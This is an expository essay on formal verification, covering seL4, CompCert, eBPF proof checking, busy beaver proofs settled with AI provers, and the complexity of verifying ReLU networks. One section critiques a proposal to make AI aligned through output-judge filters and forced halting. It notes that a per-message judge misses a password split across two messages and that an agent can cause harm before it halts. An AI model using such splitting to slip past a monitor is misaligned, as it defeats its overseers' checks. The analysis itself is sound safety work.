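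A diagonal argument shows why. Suppose a program of about 10,000 characters, written in a general-purpose language, includes an interpreter for the total language. On input *i*, it finds the *i*th program in a list of all the total language's programs of up to 2^(2^20,000) characters, runs it on *i*, and adds 1 to the result. If *i* is beyond the end of the list, it returns 0. The program always stops, because every program on the list does. It differs from the *i*th listed program on input *i*, so no listed program computes the same function. The total language can still express the function, because a finite table can hold all its nonzero values, but any program that does so must be longer than 2^(2^20,000) characters.

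No computer could get far through that list, so the example is no evidence that useful programs must be enormously long in a total language. Harper's explanation is more relevant in practice. A program in a total language has to contain the reason it stops, while a programmer using a general-purpose language can keep the proof separate from the code.

### Programs that come with proofs

In 1969 Tony Hoare published a set of rules for keeping proof and code separate but connected. The programmer attaches assertions to points in the program, and the rules determine what one must prove to be sure that each assertion holds whenever a run gets there. For a loop, the programmer supplies an invariant. Consider this program, where *n* is a natural number and the specification is that `s` ends up as n(n + 1)/2:

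```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

The invariant is that s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. Hoare's rule requires three checks:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because `s` and `i` are both 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. The pass adds i + 1 to `s`, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the new `i`. The new `i` is at most *n* because the old one was less than *n*.
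3. When the loop ends, `i` is no longer less than *n*. The invariant says that it is at most *n*, so i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2.

A separate argument shows that the loop ends, using n − i as a ranking function. None of the three checks refers to running a program. Software can generate them from the annotated code, and standard solvers can often prove them.

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to code from strangers and called it proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program itself which statement needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes it, so the recipient does not have to trust the supplier. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy.

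Sun's patch brings a version of this to eBPF. When the verifier cannot prove a program safe, it sends the question out of the kernel to a solver, which returns a proof for the kernel to check. For the program with −134 and −136, the solver showed in 715 steps that no run can reach the forbidden read. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, whereas solvers of this kind have more than 500,000. With the patch, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected, and even the largest proofs took about three seconds to check. Starovoitov (2025), who maintains eBPF, replied on the kernel's mailing list that many of the failures in Sun's collection looked alike, and asked which distinct gaps in the verifier they revealed. The 403 successes may therefore involve only a few kinds of reasoning.

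Fink and colleagues want to move the search for proofs out of the kernel altogether. Their certificates contain the loop invariants, so the kernel only has to confirm that each invariant holds when the loop begins, still holds after each pass, and shows that every memory access is safe. So far they have a prototype for a subset of eBPF programs.

Many proof assistants divide the work in the same way internally. Isabelle, like HOL Light, has a small kernel that every theorem must go through, so a bug in its automatic proof search can make an attempt fail but cannot turn a false statement into a theorem.

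### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known program built this way is seL4, a microkernel, meaning an operating system kernel reduced to a few essential functions. Device drivers, for example, run outside it as ordinary programs. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe designing the kernel and its proof together. The programmers first wrote a prototype in a restricted part of the language Haskell, and a tool translated it into the proof assistant Isabelle. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C for speed. The proof shows that the C code does only what the prototype allows, and that the prototype does only what a more abstract specification allows.

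When the team completed this proof in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the research group that maintains the proofs, it ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of verified code. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines, partly because the team had added proofs about security. Klein and colleagues estimate the work as follows:

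| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and proof that the C code meets them | 11.5 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |

"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" estimates that a team repeating the correctness proof for a new kernel would need about six person-years. In the first and larger stage of the original proof, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants, which changes to the kernel can break. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but conflicted with invariants throughout the kernel, and proving everything again took about a person-year.

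Before work on the C proof began in earnest, students and other developers who used the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code. The team found another 144 while working on the proof. Many of these were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they were often enough to crash the kernel or make it insecure. The team also made 54 changes to the code only to make the proof easier, which someone verifying another person's finished program would not be free to do.

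The seL4 project's page *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code. People have found defects in the unverified multicore versions and virtual machine support. The verified versions also include some unproved code, and people have found small defects in every class of it, including the code that starts the machine.

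CompCert is a C compiler written and proved correct in Rocq. Its theorem is that if compilation succeeds, the compiled program behaves as the source program allows. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, estimated in 2009 that it had taken about 42,000 lines of Rocq, roughly three quarters of them for the proof, and three person-years. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs. The tests found errors in every other compiler's middle stages, which transform and optimise the program. After about six years of processor time, they had found none in CompCert's middle stages, but they did find bugs in parts of CompCert that had no proof.

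These two projects are strong evidence that the approach works, because almost all the defects turned up in parts the proofs did not cover. But in both projects, experts could write down exactly what the software was for, and they were free to redesign it.

### The trusted base

A proof about a program relies on other things being correct, and these make up its trusted base. For seL4, Klein and colleagues assume that the hardware behaves as described, and that the start-up code, hand-written assembly code and cache management are correct. Originally they also had to trust the compiler, but a later proof compares the machine code directly with the C code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, that proof now covers ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

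The attempt to remove the compiler from the trusted base revealed mistakes in that base. The original proof relied on a mathematical description of what C programs mean, which differed in small ways from the compiler's interpretation. One difference concerned a rule that lets compilers assume that pointers to different types of data do not refer to the same memory. None of the differences had made the kernel misbehave, but the team had to remove them before it could combine the two proofs.

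CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor had a similar gap. It omitted the limit on a number in one instruction, which has only 16 bits and must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. In the random tests, CompCert produced this instruction with −44,432. The proof could not reveal the error because it relied on the description, which allowed the instruction. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it.

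Even an accurate specification may leave out something that users care about. After seL4 had been proved correct, the team set out to prove that it could keep information in one part of a system from reaching another. They found many channels through which information could pass, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Klein and colleagues do not count these as defects in the code, which did what the specification required. Users who need this secrecy must configure the system to close the channels.

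A checker can be a weak point. Fink warns that bugs in the eBPF verifier can let malicious programs into the kernel. Sun's patch keeps the existing verifier and adds a proof checker, so more code has to be correct. A kernel that only checked certificates could have a smaller trusted base, but its safety policy would have to correctly describe every kernel function an eBPF program may call, and those functions keep changing.

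### Aligned components and forced halting

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, so they propose that developers start from a few models and operations that have been proved aligned, and build larger systems only from these. If each operation preserves alignment, every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems.

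By "aligned" they mean that a judge function, a program that examines an input and an output, approves every output the system gives. Their simplest way to guarantee this is a filter:

```
filtered(i):
    o = model(i)
    if judge(i, o) = yes:
        return o
    else:
        return a default output that the judge approves
```

Whatever the model is, `filtered` returns only approved outputs. The proof takes one line and needs no knowledge of the model's internals, which makes this the most practical part of the proposal. But the filter protects users only as well as the judge identifies harmful outputs. Melo and colleagues compare the filter to the trained classifiers that some companies use to screen language model outputs, and note that those classifiers come without proofs. They assume the judge is correct, but whether anyone can write a correct judge for harm in the world depends on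 whether that harm can be specified.

Their other requirement is that the system must always halt, for instance because a counter cuts it off. They claim that guaranteed halting makes the system's other properties decidable as well. For systems with unlimited inputs, this is false. Take any program `a` and input `i`, and write:

```
t(n):
    run a on i for n steps
    if a has stopped:
        return 1
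    else:
        return 0
```

This program halts for every *n*, and it returns 1 for some *n* if and only if `a` halts on `i`. So no algorithm can decide, for every program that always halts, whether that program ever returns 1.

An exhaustive check requires a limit on the input. Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network that accepts inputs of exactly *L* bits, so a computer could in principle try all 2^*L* of them. A single step limit for every input also works, since a program can read only so much in a fixed number of steps. In practice, neither limit makes an exhaustive check feasible, because a prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, allows 2^8,000 possibilities. Melo and colleagues recognise that the problem remains intractable and that halting does not make a system aligned.

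Guaranteed halting is also useful because it gives the filter an output to judge and ensures that users receive an answer. It is not needed to block harmful outputs, because the filter releases nothing if the model runs forever. The safety of the answers users do receive depends on the judge.

An agent that acts while it runs can do harm long before it halts. `HaltHarm`, from the argument about the harming problem, does harm and then halts. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting a system's running time to something like 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000, but 2^80 steps would still take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. They also point out that a judge that checks outputs one at a time gives no guarantee about an agent that calls a model in a loop. For example, a judge that blocks any message containing a password would pass two messages that each contain half of it. A system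 built from approved parts therefore needs a separate proof that combining them preserves alignment.

They also suggest giving the system a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any reward for continuing. They write that this mathematically guarantees halting. The guarantee holds only if the system really chooses its actions by that function and can end the penalty by stopping. Those are claims about the system's behaviour that would need a proof, whereas a counter outside the model doesn't depend on them.

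Some systems are dangerous if they stop. An aircraft's control software should keep running until the flight ends, and an operating system kernel should run indefinitely. Engineers want seL4, one such kernel, to finish each request in time. Klein and colleagues calculated that, on one test board, the longest uninterruptible part of a system call takes 436 microseconds. The same kind of limit would suit an AI system that must respond promptly and stay in service.

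The proposal also needs base models to start from. Melo and colleagues describe only one, a classifier that outputs its confidence that an image shows a cat, and leave language models to future work. A final operation forces the classifier's output to lie between 0 and 1, so that users can read it as a probability. This guarantee holds for every image, but the classifier can still output 0.99 for a picture of a dog.

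Engineers therefore have no capable model to build from that comes with a proof that its answers are acceptable. The seL4 team could write each function with an invariant in mind, whereas training a neural network produces millions or billions of numbers without invariants. The approach fits the ordinary software around a model much better. Engineers could write the container, the step counter and the code that applies the filter the way the seL4 team wrote its kernel, and prove that no output reaches the outside world without the judge's approval.

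## Who finds the proofs: busy beaver machines and AI provers

A proof checker is no use until someone or something finds a proof. For seL4, that took experts years. A program can eventually find any proof in a fixed formal system by checking every possible text, so finding one doesn't strictly require the insight that Lucas and Penrose would say such experts have and algorithms lack. But for most proofs of interest this search would outlast the universe, while people sometimes finish in months. The practical question is whether programs can also find hard proofs in a reasonable time, and what work people would still have to do.

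The busy beaver game is a mathematical game about very small programs. Its players try to settle whether each program of a given size ever stops. The game provides good evidence because players can't choose the easy cases and nobody wrote the programs with a proof in mind.

### The busy beaver function

The programs are Turing machines with an endless tape of cells, each of which holds 0 or 1 and starts at 0. A machine has a fixed number of states and is always in one of them. At each step it reads the cell under its head and looks up its state and the symbol in a table. The entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move one cell, and the next state. If the entry is empty, the machine halts.

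In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any halting machine with *n* states takes when it starts on a blank tape. If a program could compute S(n) for every *n*, it could solve the halting problem for blank tapes. The program would run an *n*-state machine for S(n) steps, and if the machine had not halted by then, it never would. But the halting problem is undecidable even for blank tapes, because a machine can start by writing whatever input it needs. So no program computes S(n) for every *n*.

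Each value of S is still a specific number, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value twenty years later. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted the next year that nobody would ever prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. In 2024, an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved this. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

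They had to show that every five-state machine either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts. That meant solving the halting problem for a finite class of programs, which the halting theorem allows.

### From 16 trillion machines to 13

A five-state table has ten entries. Each entry can be empty or hold one of 20 instructions, so there are 21^10 = 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables. The collaborators started with an empty table and filled in an entry only when the machine reached it, making a copy of the table for each possible instruction. Suppose the first entry tells the machine to write 0, move right and stay in the same state. The machine then moves right forever and never uses the other nine entries, so one short proof covers all 794 billion ways of filling them in. The collaborators also avoided duplicates that differ only in the names of their states or in a swap of left and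 right. That left 181,385,789 machines.

To settle these, they wrote programs that they call deciders. A decider always stops, and it returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". It is not a decision procedure in the usual sense, because it may give up. Each machine went through a series of methods until one of them settled it:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for a halt or a loop | 175,373,810 |
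| Closed sets of short tape patterns | 6,005,142 |
| Treating repeated blocks on the tape as repeating any number of times | 6,577 |
| Checking a certificate found beforehand | 40 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |

Looking for loops settled 96.7% of the machines. A machine will repeat itself forever if it returns to the same state with the same tape and head position, or if it keeps repeating the same moves further and further along a blank part of the tape. Looking for patterns on the tape settled another 3.3%. Only 6,837 machines, fewer than one in 26,000, needed any other method.

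### A closed set of tape patterns

The pattern method looks for an invariant, a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set never halts, for the same reason that `x` never reaches 0 in a loop that keeps it odd. The set may include configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes the set much easier to describe than the exact run.

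Here is a small machine on which the method works by hand:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | halt |
| B | write 0, move left, go to C | halt |
| C | halt | write 1, move right, go to A |

The method tracks only the cell under the head and its two neighbours. Let `1 [B0] 0` mean that the machine is in state B and reading 0, with a 1 on the left and a 0 on the right. The machine starts at `0 [A0] 0`. It writes 1, moves right and enters state B, so the 1 becomes the left neighbour. The new right neighbour must be 0, because that part of the tape has only ever held 0s. The new pattern is therefore `1 [B0] 0`.

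Now the machine moves left, and a cell comes into view on that side. The method keeps a list of the symbols that have gone out of view on the left, and it allows for every symbol on the list. At first the list contains only 0, but later it contains 1 too. Continuing in this way produces five patterns:

```
0 [A0] 0   leads to   1 [B0] 0
1 [B0] 0   leads to   0 [C1] 0  or  1 [C1] 0
0 [C1] 0   leads to   1 [A0] 0
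1 [C1] 0   leads to   1 [A0] 0
1 [A0] 0   leads to   1 [B0] 0
```

Each pattern leads only to others in the list, and none makes the machine halt, so these five lines are enough to prove that the machine runs forever.

The collaborators' version looks at longer stretches of tape on each side of the head. For about 887,000 machines, it also had to record, for each cell, which states the machine was in on its recent visits. The search always finishes because only finitely many patterns of a given length exist. If the search reaches a pattern that would make the machine halt, it returns "unknown", since the machine itself may never reach that pattern.

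For each of the 40 machines with certificates, the final proof contains a ready-made description of a closed set and only checks it. Seventeen of these certificates use a more general kind of description, which can count symbols. A brute-force search found most of the 17, and people built the largest ones by hand.

### The machines that needed their own proofs

Thirteen machines were left that no decider could settle. Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had already identified all of them in 2003, either as machines his own program could not settle or as ones he thought he could settle with a proof by hand.

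Skelet #1 turned out to be an ordinary looping machine, but its loop begins only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, and each round takes 8,468,569,863 steps. No computer could reach the loop one step at a time. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found it with accelerated simulation, which uses proved rules to skip long stretches of a run. For example, suppose a machine in some state crosses a block of 1s from left to right, turning each into 0. One can prove by induction that it crosses any block of *k* cells in *k* steps. A simulator can then cross a block of a trillion cells in one move. Ligocki worked out the machine's behaviour in detail, and a contributor called mei confirmed the result in the proof assistant Rocq.

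Five others, known as the Finned machines, keep three numbers on the tape. They change these numbers in ways that preserve a linear relation between them, and they would halt if the relation ever failed. The last machine to be solved was Skelet #17. It keeps a list of numbers and halts only if the first two are 0 and all the rest are even. Proving that this never happens took almost 7,000 lines of Rocq.

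These proofs needed ideas about particular machines, and finding such ideas seems to take human insight. But general methods can later handle machines that once needed individual proofs. Blanchard and colleagues mention a later decider that reportedly settles the Finned machines automatically.

### "To the author's satisfaction"

Brady's proof for four states also ended with machines that his programs could not settle. He studied long printouts of their runs and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none of them would stop. He was right, but his readers had to trust him. Georgiev's results were also hard to check, because his program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code.

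The proof for five states requires much less trust. An anonymous contributor called mxdys combined the collaborators' methods with new ones, programmed the list of machines and the deciders in Rocq, and proved them correct there. Rocq then ran them. Anyone who trusts Rocq has to read only a 121-line file, which states the theorem and defines its terms. The whole check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. It also confirms Brady's value for four states.

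Nobody used AI code completion to write the Rocq proof. So in 2024, people still supplied the ideas, and programs applied them to nearly all the machines.

### Six states

The same method of listing machines gives about 33 billion with six states. BusyBeaverWiki, which the collaborators maintain, lists 1,458,704 of them as unsettled in May 2023. Its monthly research report, *TMBR* (2025), gives 1,416 for November 2025. By 30 September 2026, 797 remained, counting equivalent machines once.

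Showing even that a six-state machine halts can require a proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, mxdys found the longest-running known example in June 2025. If N is the value of a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), with 65,536 twos, then the machine runs for more steps than the value of a tower with N twos. Writing out such numbers in standard notation is physically impossible, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). Nobody could run the machine until it stops, so a proof, which Rocq has checked, is the only way people know that it halts.

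Some of the remaining machines are tied to problems that look extremely hard. The best known is Antihydra, whose behaviour follows a simple rule for whole numbers. If the number is even, multiply it by 3/2, and if it is odd, subtract 1 and then multiply by 3/2. Starting from 8, this gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 39, 57, 84 and so on. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

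If each number were odd or even at random, like a coin toss, about half would be odd. The odd numbers would by now be so far short of a two-to-one majority that their chance of ever exceeding it would be below 1 in 10^200,000,000. But the rule is deterministic, and nobody has proved that it keeps producing odd and even numbers in roughly equal amounts. Blanchard and colleagues also point to a machine that has been proved never to halt, although a bad probabilistic model predicts that it certainly will.

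The rule resembles the notoriously difficult Collatz problem, which asks whether every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The collaborators call machines that contain such problems Cryptids. They knew of about a dozen with six states in 2025, and BusyBeaverWiki's April *TMBR* (2026) reports another. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they note that such predictions have a poor record.

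If people could tell whether any program halts, they could tell whether Antihydra does, since its whole table has just twelve entries. Those who study it are in Brady's position, fairly sure that it runs forever but without an argument that a proof checker would accept. Someone may still find a proof, so this does not refute the view that human insight exceeds any algorithm. It does show that the supposed ability is missing in a case where it would be very useful.

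### Machines that search for contradictions

Larger machines can search a whole formal system for a contradiction, like the program described earlier that lists the consequences of the axioms of set theory. A 748-state machine does this for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove that it never halts.

ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(748) either. If it proved that the value was some number *k*, it could also prove that the machine has not halted after *k* steps, and therefore that the machine never halts. The same applies to every larger number of states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot prove even the value of S(20).

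People compete to build smaller machines of this kind. On 5 September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that the record was 549 states and suggested that AI companies put money into lowering it. Less than three weeks later, a Twitter user announced a 387-state machine found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the end of the month the record was 256 states, and a formal proof was in progress.

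A case from November shows AI systems contributing new mathematics as well as smaller machines. New Foundations is an alternative set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. A contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations is inconsistent. According to the wiki, as quoted in theHigherGeometer (2026), the work includes a new theorem that a related and apparently weaker theory can interpret New Foundations. This means one can translate the statements of New Foundations into the related theory so that every theorem of New Foundations becomes a theorem of the related theory. If the related theory is consistent, New Foundations is too. GPT-6 Astra produced the informal idea for the proof, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 turned it into Lean code.

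Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw had already proved that New Foundations is consistent, so the 192-state machine never halts. Mathematicians can't prove this from the axioms of New Foundations, but they can from other axioms, and Lean can check their proof. The limit applies to one set of axioms, so getting past it doesn't require an ability that computers lack.

### The Riemann machine

A machine can also search for a counterexample to a famous conjecture. For Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, 25 states are enough. For the Riemann hypothesis, Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Scott Aaronson built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia presented one with 120 states.

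For years nobody knew whether the 744-state machine would halt. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Both machines therefore run forever. The proof also shows that Koellner's example of a system whose consistency was hard to judge, Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom, is consistent, because all its axioms are true.

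People checked this proof before anyone understood it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, it has about 17 million lines of Lean, and Claude's attempts to produce a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within hours, Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon University had each compiled it, which means Lean accepted every step. Sutherland then repeated the check with a variant of Lean, in case the proof exploited a bug in the original. Another tool, a comparator, checks that the code has not redefined a term to make the theorem trivial. Six days later, in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) described the hypothesis as verified and asked whether anyone would ever understand the proof.

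Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, objects that mathematics is about asking why, and that this proof doesn't explain why. That is a serious objection to the proof as mathematics, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the 744-state machine halts. Understanding a proof is still useful for software, because engineers who change a program need to know which parts of its proof still hold.

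On the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that proposes a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. The work involved no AI. An earlier attempt by Masullo had failed, and many number theorists were waiting for further checks. Even if the manuscript is correct, an AI system helped to find a proof at about the same time, so the problem did not require an exclusively human ability.

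### Proofs that AI systems write about programs

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a single problem that many people have worked on, the busy beaver game offers thousands of obscure problems. Its players have recorded what happened when they gave these problems to AI systems.

AI provers have progressed quickly. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which AI systems proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas, or intermediate results, in the Rocq proof for four states, all of which people had already proved. By 2026, AI systems were working on machines that nobody had formally settled. In April, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(2,5)*, a contributor used the AI prover Aristotle to write a Lean proof for a problem from a machine with two states and five symbols. mxdys then used language models to prove the result again in Rocq.

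BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for August reports that mxdys used a language model to produce Rocq proofs for 20 six-state machines, 16 of them from one family. The model also wrote 32 other Rocq proofs and helped find settings for existing deciders that settled ten more machines. Another contributor, carrino, used Claude to finish the four-state case of a variant of the game, which measures how long a machine can run before it stops using one of its states. Settling the last 290 machines showed that the maximum is 32,779,478 steps.

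AI systems have also written deciders, a task that was the main human contribution to the work on five states. In the programming language Fractran, a program is a list of fractions. It repeatedly multiplies a number by the first fraction that gives a whole number, and it stops when none does. A contributor had Claude Opus 4.8 write two deciders for Fractran programs of size 23. The deciders cut the number of unsettled programs from 21,233 to 694, and further work settled 602 of those individually. Within days, only 13 were left, 12 of which contained problems like Antihydra's.

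In September, the number of unsettled six-state machines fell by 202, compared with 65 in August. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September calls the growing use of AI solvers a large factor. One contributor reported using Aristotle and GPT-6 to solve 21 of the last 60 machines with two states and five symbols.

The same page lists 231,432 Fractran programs of size 24 as unsettled when AI-written deciders are excluded, and 10,838 when they are included. A decider without a correctness proof may be unsound, whoever wrote it, and a mistake in it could affect thousands of verdicts. A Rocq proof about a single machine carries much less risk, because the proof checker checks it whether a person or an AI wrote it.

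Most of these reports describe successes and don't say how many attempts failed, so they give no success rate. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives one for open problems in mathematics. Tom Adamczewski built a benchmark from 492 open conjectures about number sequences, which a team at Google DeepMind had written in Lean. The benchmark accepts only a formal proof that a conjecture is true or that it is false. In August 2026, the best model settled 147 of the conjectures, or 30%. Open conjectures are a hard test because the people who proposed them had not managed to prove them.

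The Turing machines and Fractran programs discussed here are much smaller than ordinary software and simpler to specify. A six-state machine has at most twelve instructions, and its specification is just "never halts". A kernel such as seL4 has thousands of lines of code and many interdependent invariants, and somebody has to decide what it should do. Ordinary C programs fall in between. In the test described earlier, when GPT-5 correctly judged that such programs can run forever, it failed to give a valid witness more than half the time. The busy beaver results from 2026 suggest that newer models are much better at supplying evidence for their verdicts, but these results don't measure how well the models verify large software systems.

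### Ingenuity and the choice of axioms

Turing distinguished intuition from ingenuity, which he thought patient search could in principle replace, and his distinction fits this history well. In the work on five states, people needed ingenuity to invent the deciders and to notice, for instance, that the Finned machines preserve a linear relation. Two years later, AI systems were writing deciders and proofs about individual machines, and one had an original idea about New Foundations. Programs can now do much of the work of finding invariants and proofs in practice, even though it can feel like insight to a person doing it. People still chose the problems and ran the systems, and the reports often do not say who had which idea, so it is hard to tell how far the AI systems would have got alone.

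Turing used "intuition" for judgements that no proof in the system supplies, and there is less evidence here. No search inside ZF can find a proof that the 256-state machine runs forever, unless ZF is inconsistent. People who believe that it runs forever are relying on ZF being consistent, which they believe on other grounds, such as a century of use without a known contradiction. A program that takes "ZF is consistent" as an axiom can reach the same conclusion in a few steps. Any human advantage would therefore lie in knowing which axioms to accept.

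The proof for five states needed no such advantage. It adds only one axiom to Rocq's own rules, and mathematicians widely accept it: two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. People also had to check that the 121-line file states the theorem they meant.

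## Whether a neural network is an arbitrary program

It is hard to determine whether busy beaver machines halt because nothing in a machine's table limits how long it runs. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it computes an output in one pass through its layers and every run takes the same number of steps. Each layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. In a ReLU network, the function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

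Nobody can check a claim about all of a neural network's inputs by running the network on each one, because the inputs are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. For ReLU networks, splitting the inputs into cases solves this problem.

### Two units, four cases

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two units, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The claim is that y ≤ 1. A unit is active if the number going into its ReLU is positive, so there are four cases:

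| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x > 0 | y = x, at most 1 |
| inactive | active | x < 0 | y = −x, at most 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | y = 0 |
| active | active | never | none |

The claim holds in every case that can happen, so it holds for every input.

The same method works for any ReLU network and any claim made of linear inequalities. Once we fix which units are active, the output is a linear function of the input, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce this pattern of active units. We can then use linear programming, which is fast, to check whether any of those inputs violates the claim. There are finitely many patterns, so the method always stops with the right answer. It is therefore a decision procedure for all ReLU networks. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out because a network that makes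 a single pass can't run arbitrary programs.

With n units there are up to 2^n patterns, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10^90. Many of them may be impossible, like the last row of the table. A layer of 1,000 units with only two inputs divides the plane of inputs into at most 500,501 regions, far fewer than 2^1,000. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units has at most on the order of n^(hd) regions. This bound is little help for images, which have thousands of inputs, or for deep networks. A layer of two units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length, so twenty such layers can cut a single input's range into about a million pieces.

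### Why the general problem is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presents a solver for ReLU networks and argues that the problem it solves is NP-complete. The problem is to determine whether any input in an allowed region gives an output in a forbidden region, where both regions are defined by linear inequalities. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete problems, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

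Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the result was right but that both halves of the proof had flaws. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate, but they had not shown that one can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active units as the certificate, and linear programming then checks whether a violating input activates exactly those units. Their argument also implies that if any violating input exists, a short one does too.

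The other half translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to make all the clauses true at once. Let inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. Then the clause "A or B or C" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For "not C", put 1 − c in place of c. If the network adds up the results for m clauses, it can output m exactly when the puzzle has a solution, provided that the inputs are all 0 or 1.

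Without that condition the translation fails. For example, a = b = c = 1/3 also gives 1, although none of the three is true. Katz and colleagues added units meant to exclude such values, but these let through an input of 1/2. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is the two-unit network from above, shifted. It is 0 only if x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 forces each input to be one or the other.

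The general problem remains NP-hard even for some simple kinds of network. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves it for networks with at most four units in each layer. Froese and colleagues show that even estimating a network's largest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. However, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is fixed, because the number of patterns of active and inactive units is then fixed too.

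The opposite problem is to prove a network safe by showing that no violating input exists. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) classifies this problem as coNP-complete. A violating input is a short certificate that a network is unsafe, but unless NP equals coNP, no system of certificates has a comparably short one for every safe network.

### What the hardness means for one network

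NP-hardness describes how the running time of a general method must grow on the worst networks. It doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Take 50 inputs between −1 and 1, and a network of 100 units that outputs

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + … + ReLU(x₅₀) + ReLU(−x₅₀).

The signs of the inputs alone give 2^50 cases, about a thousand trillion. But the claim that the output is at most 50 has a one-line proof, because each pair of units contributes at most 1.

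The networks in the hardness proofs were built to encode logic puzzles rather than trained. One might hope that they are hard to verify only because their weights are set exactly, and that the slight irregularity of real weights would remove the difficulty. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on specially built problems but fast on average once a little random noise is added to them.

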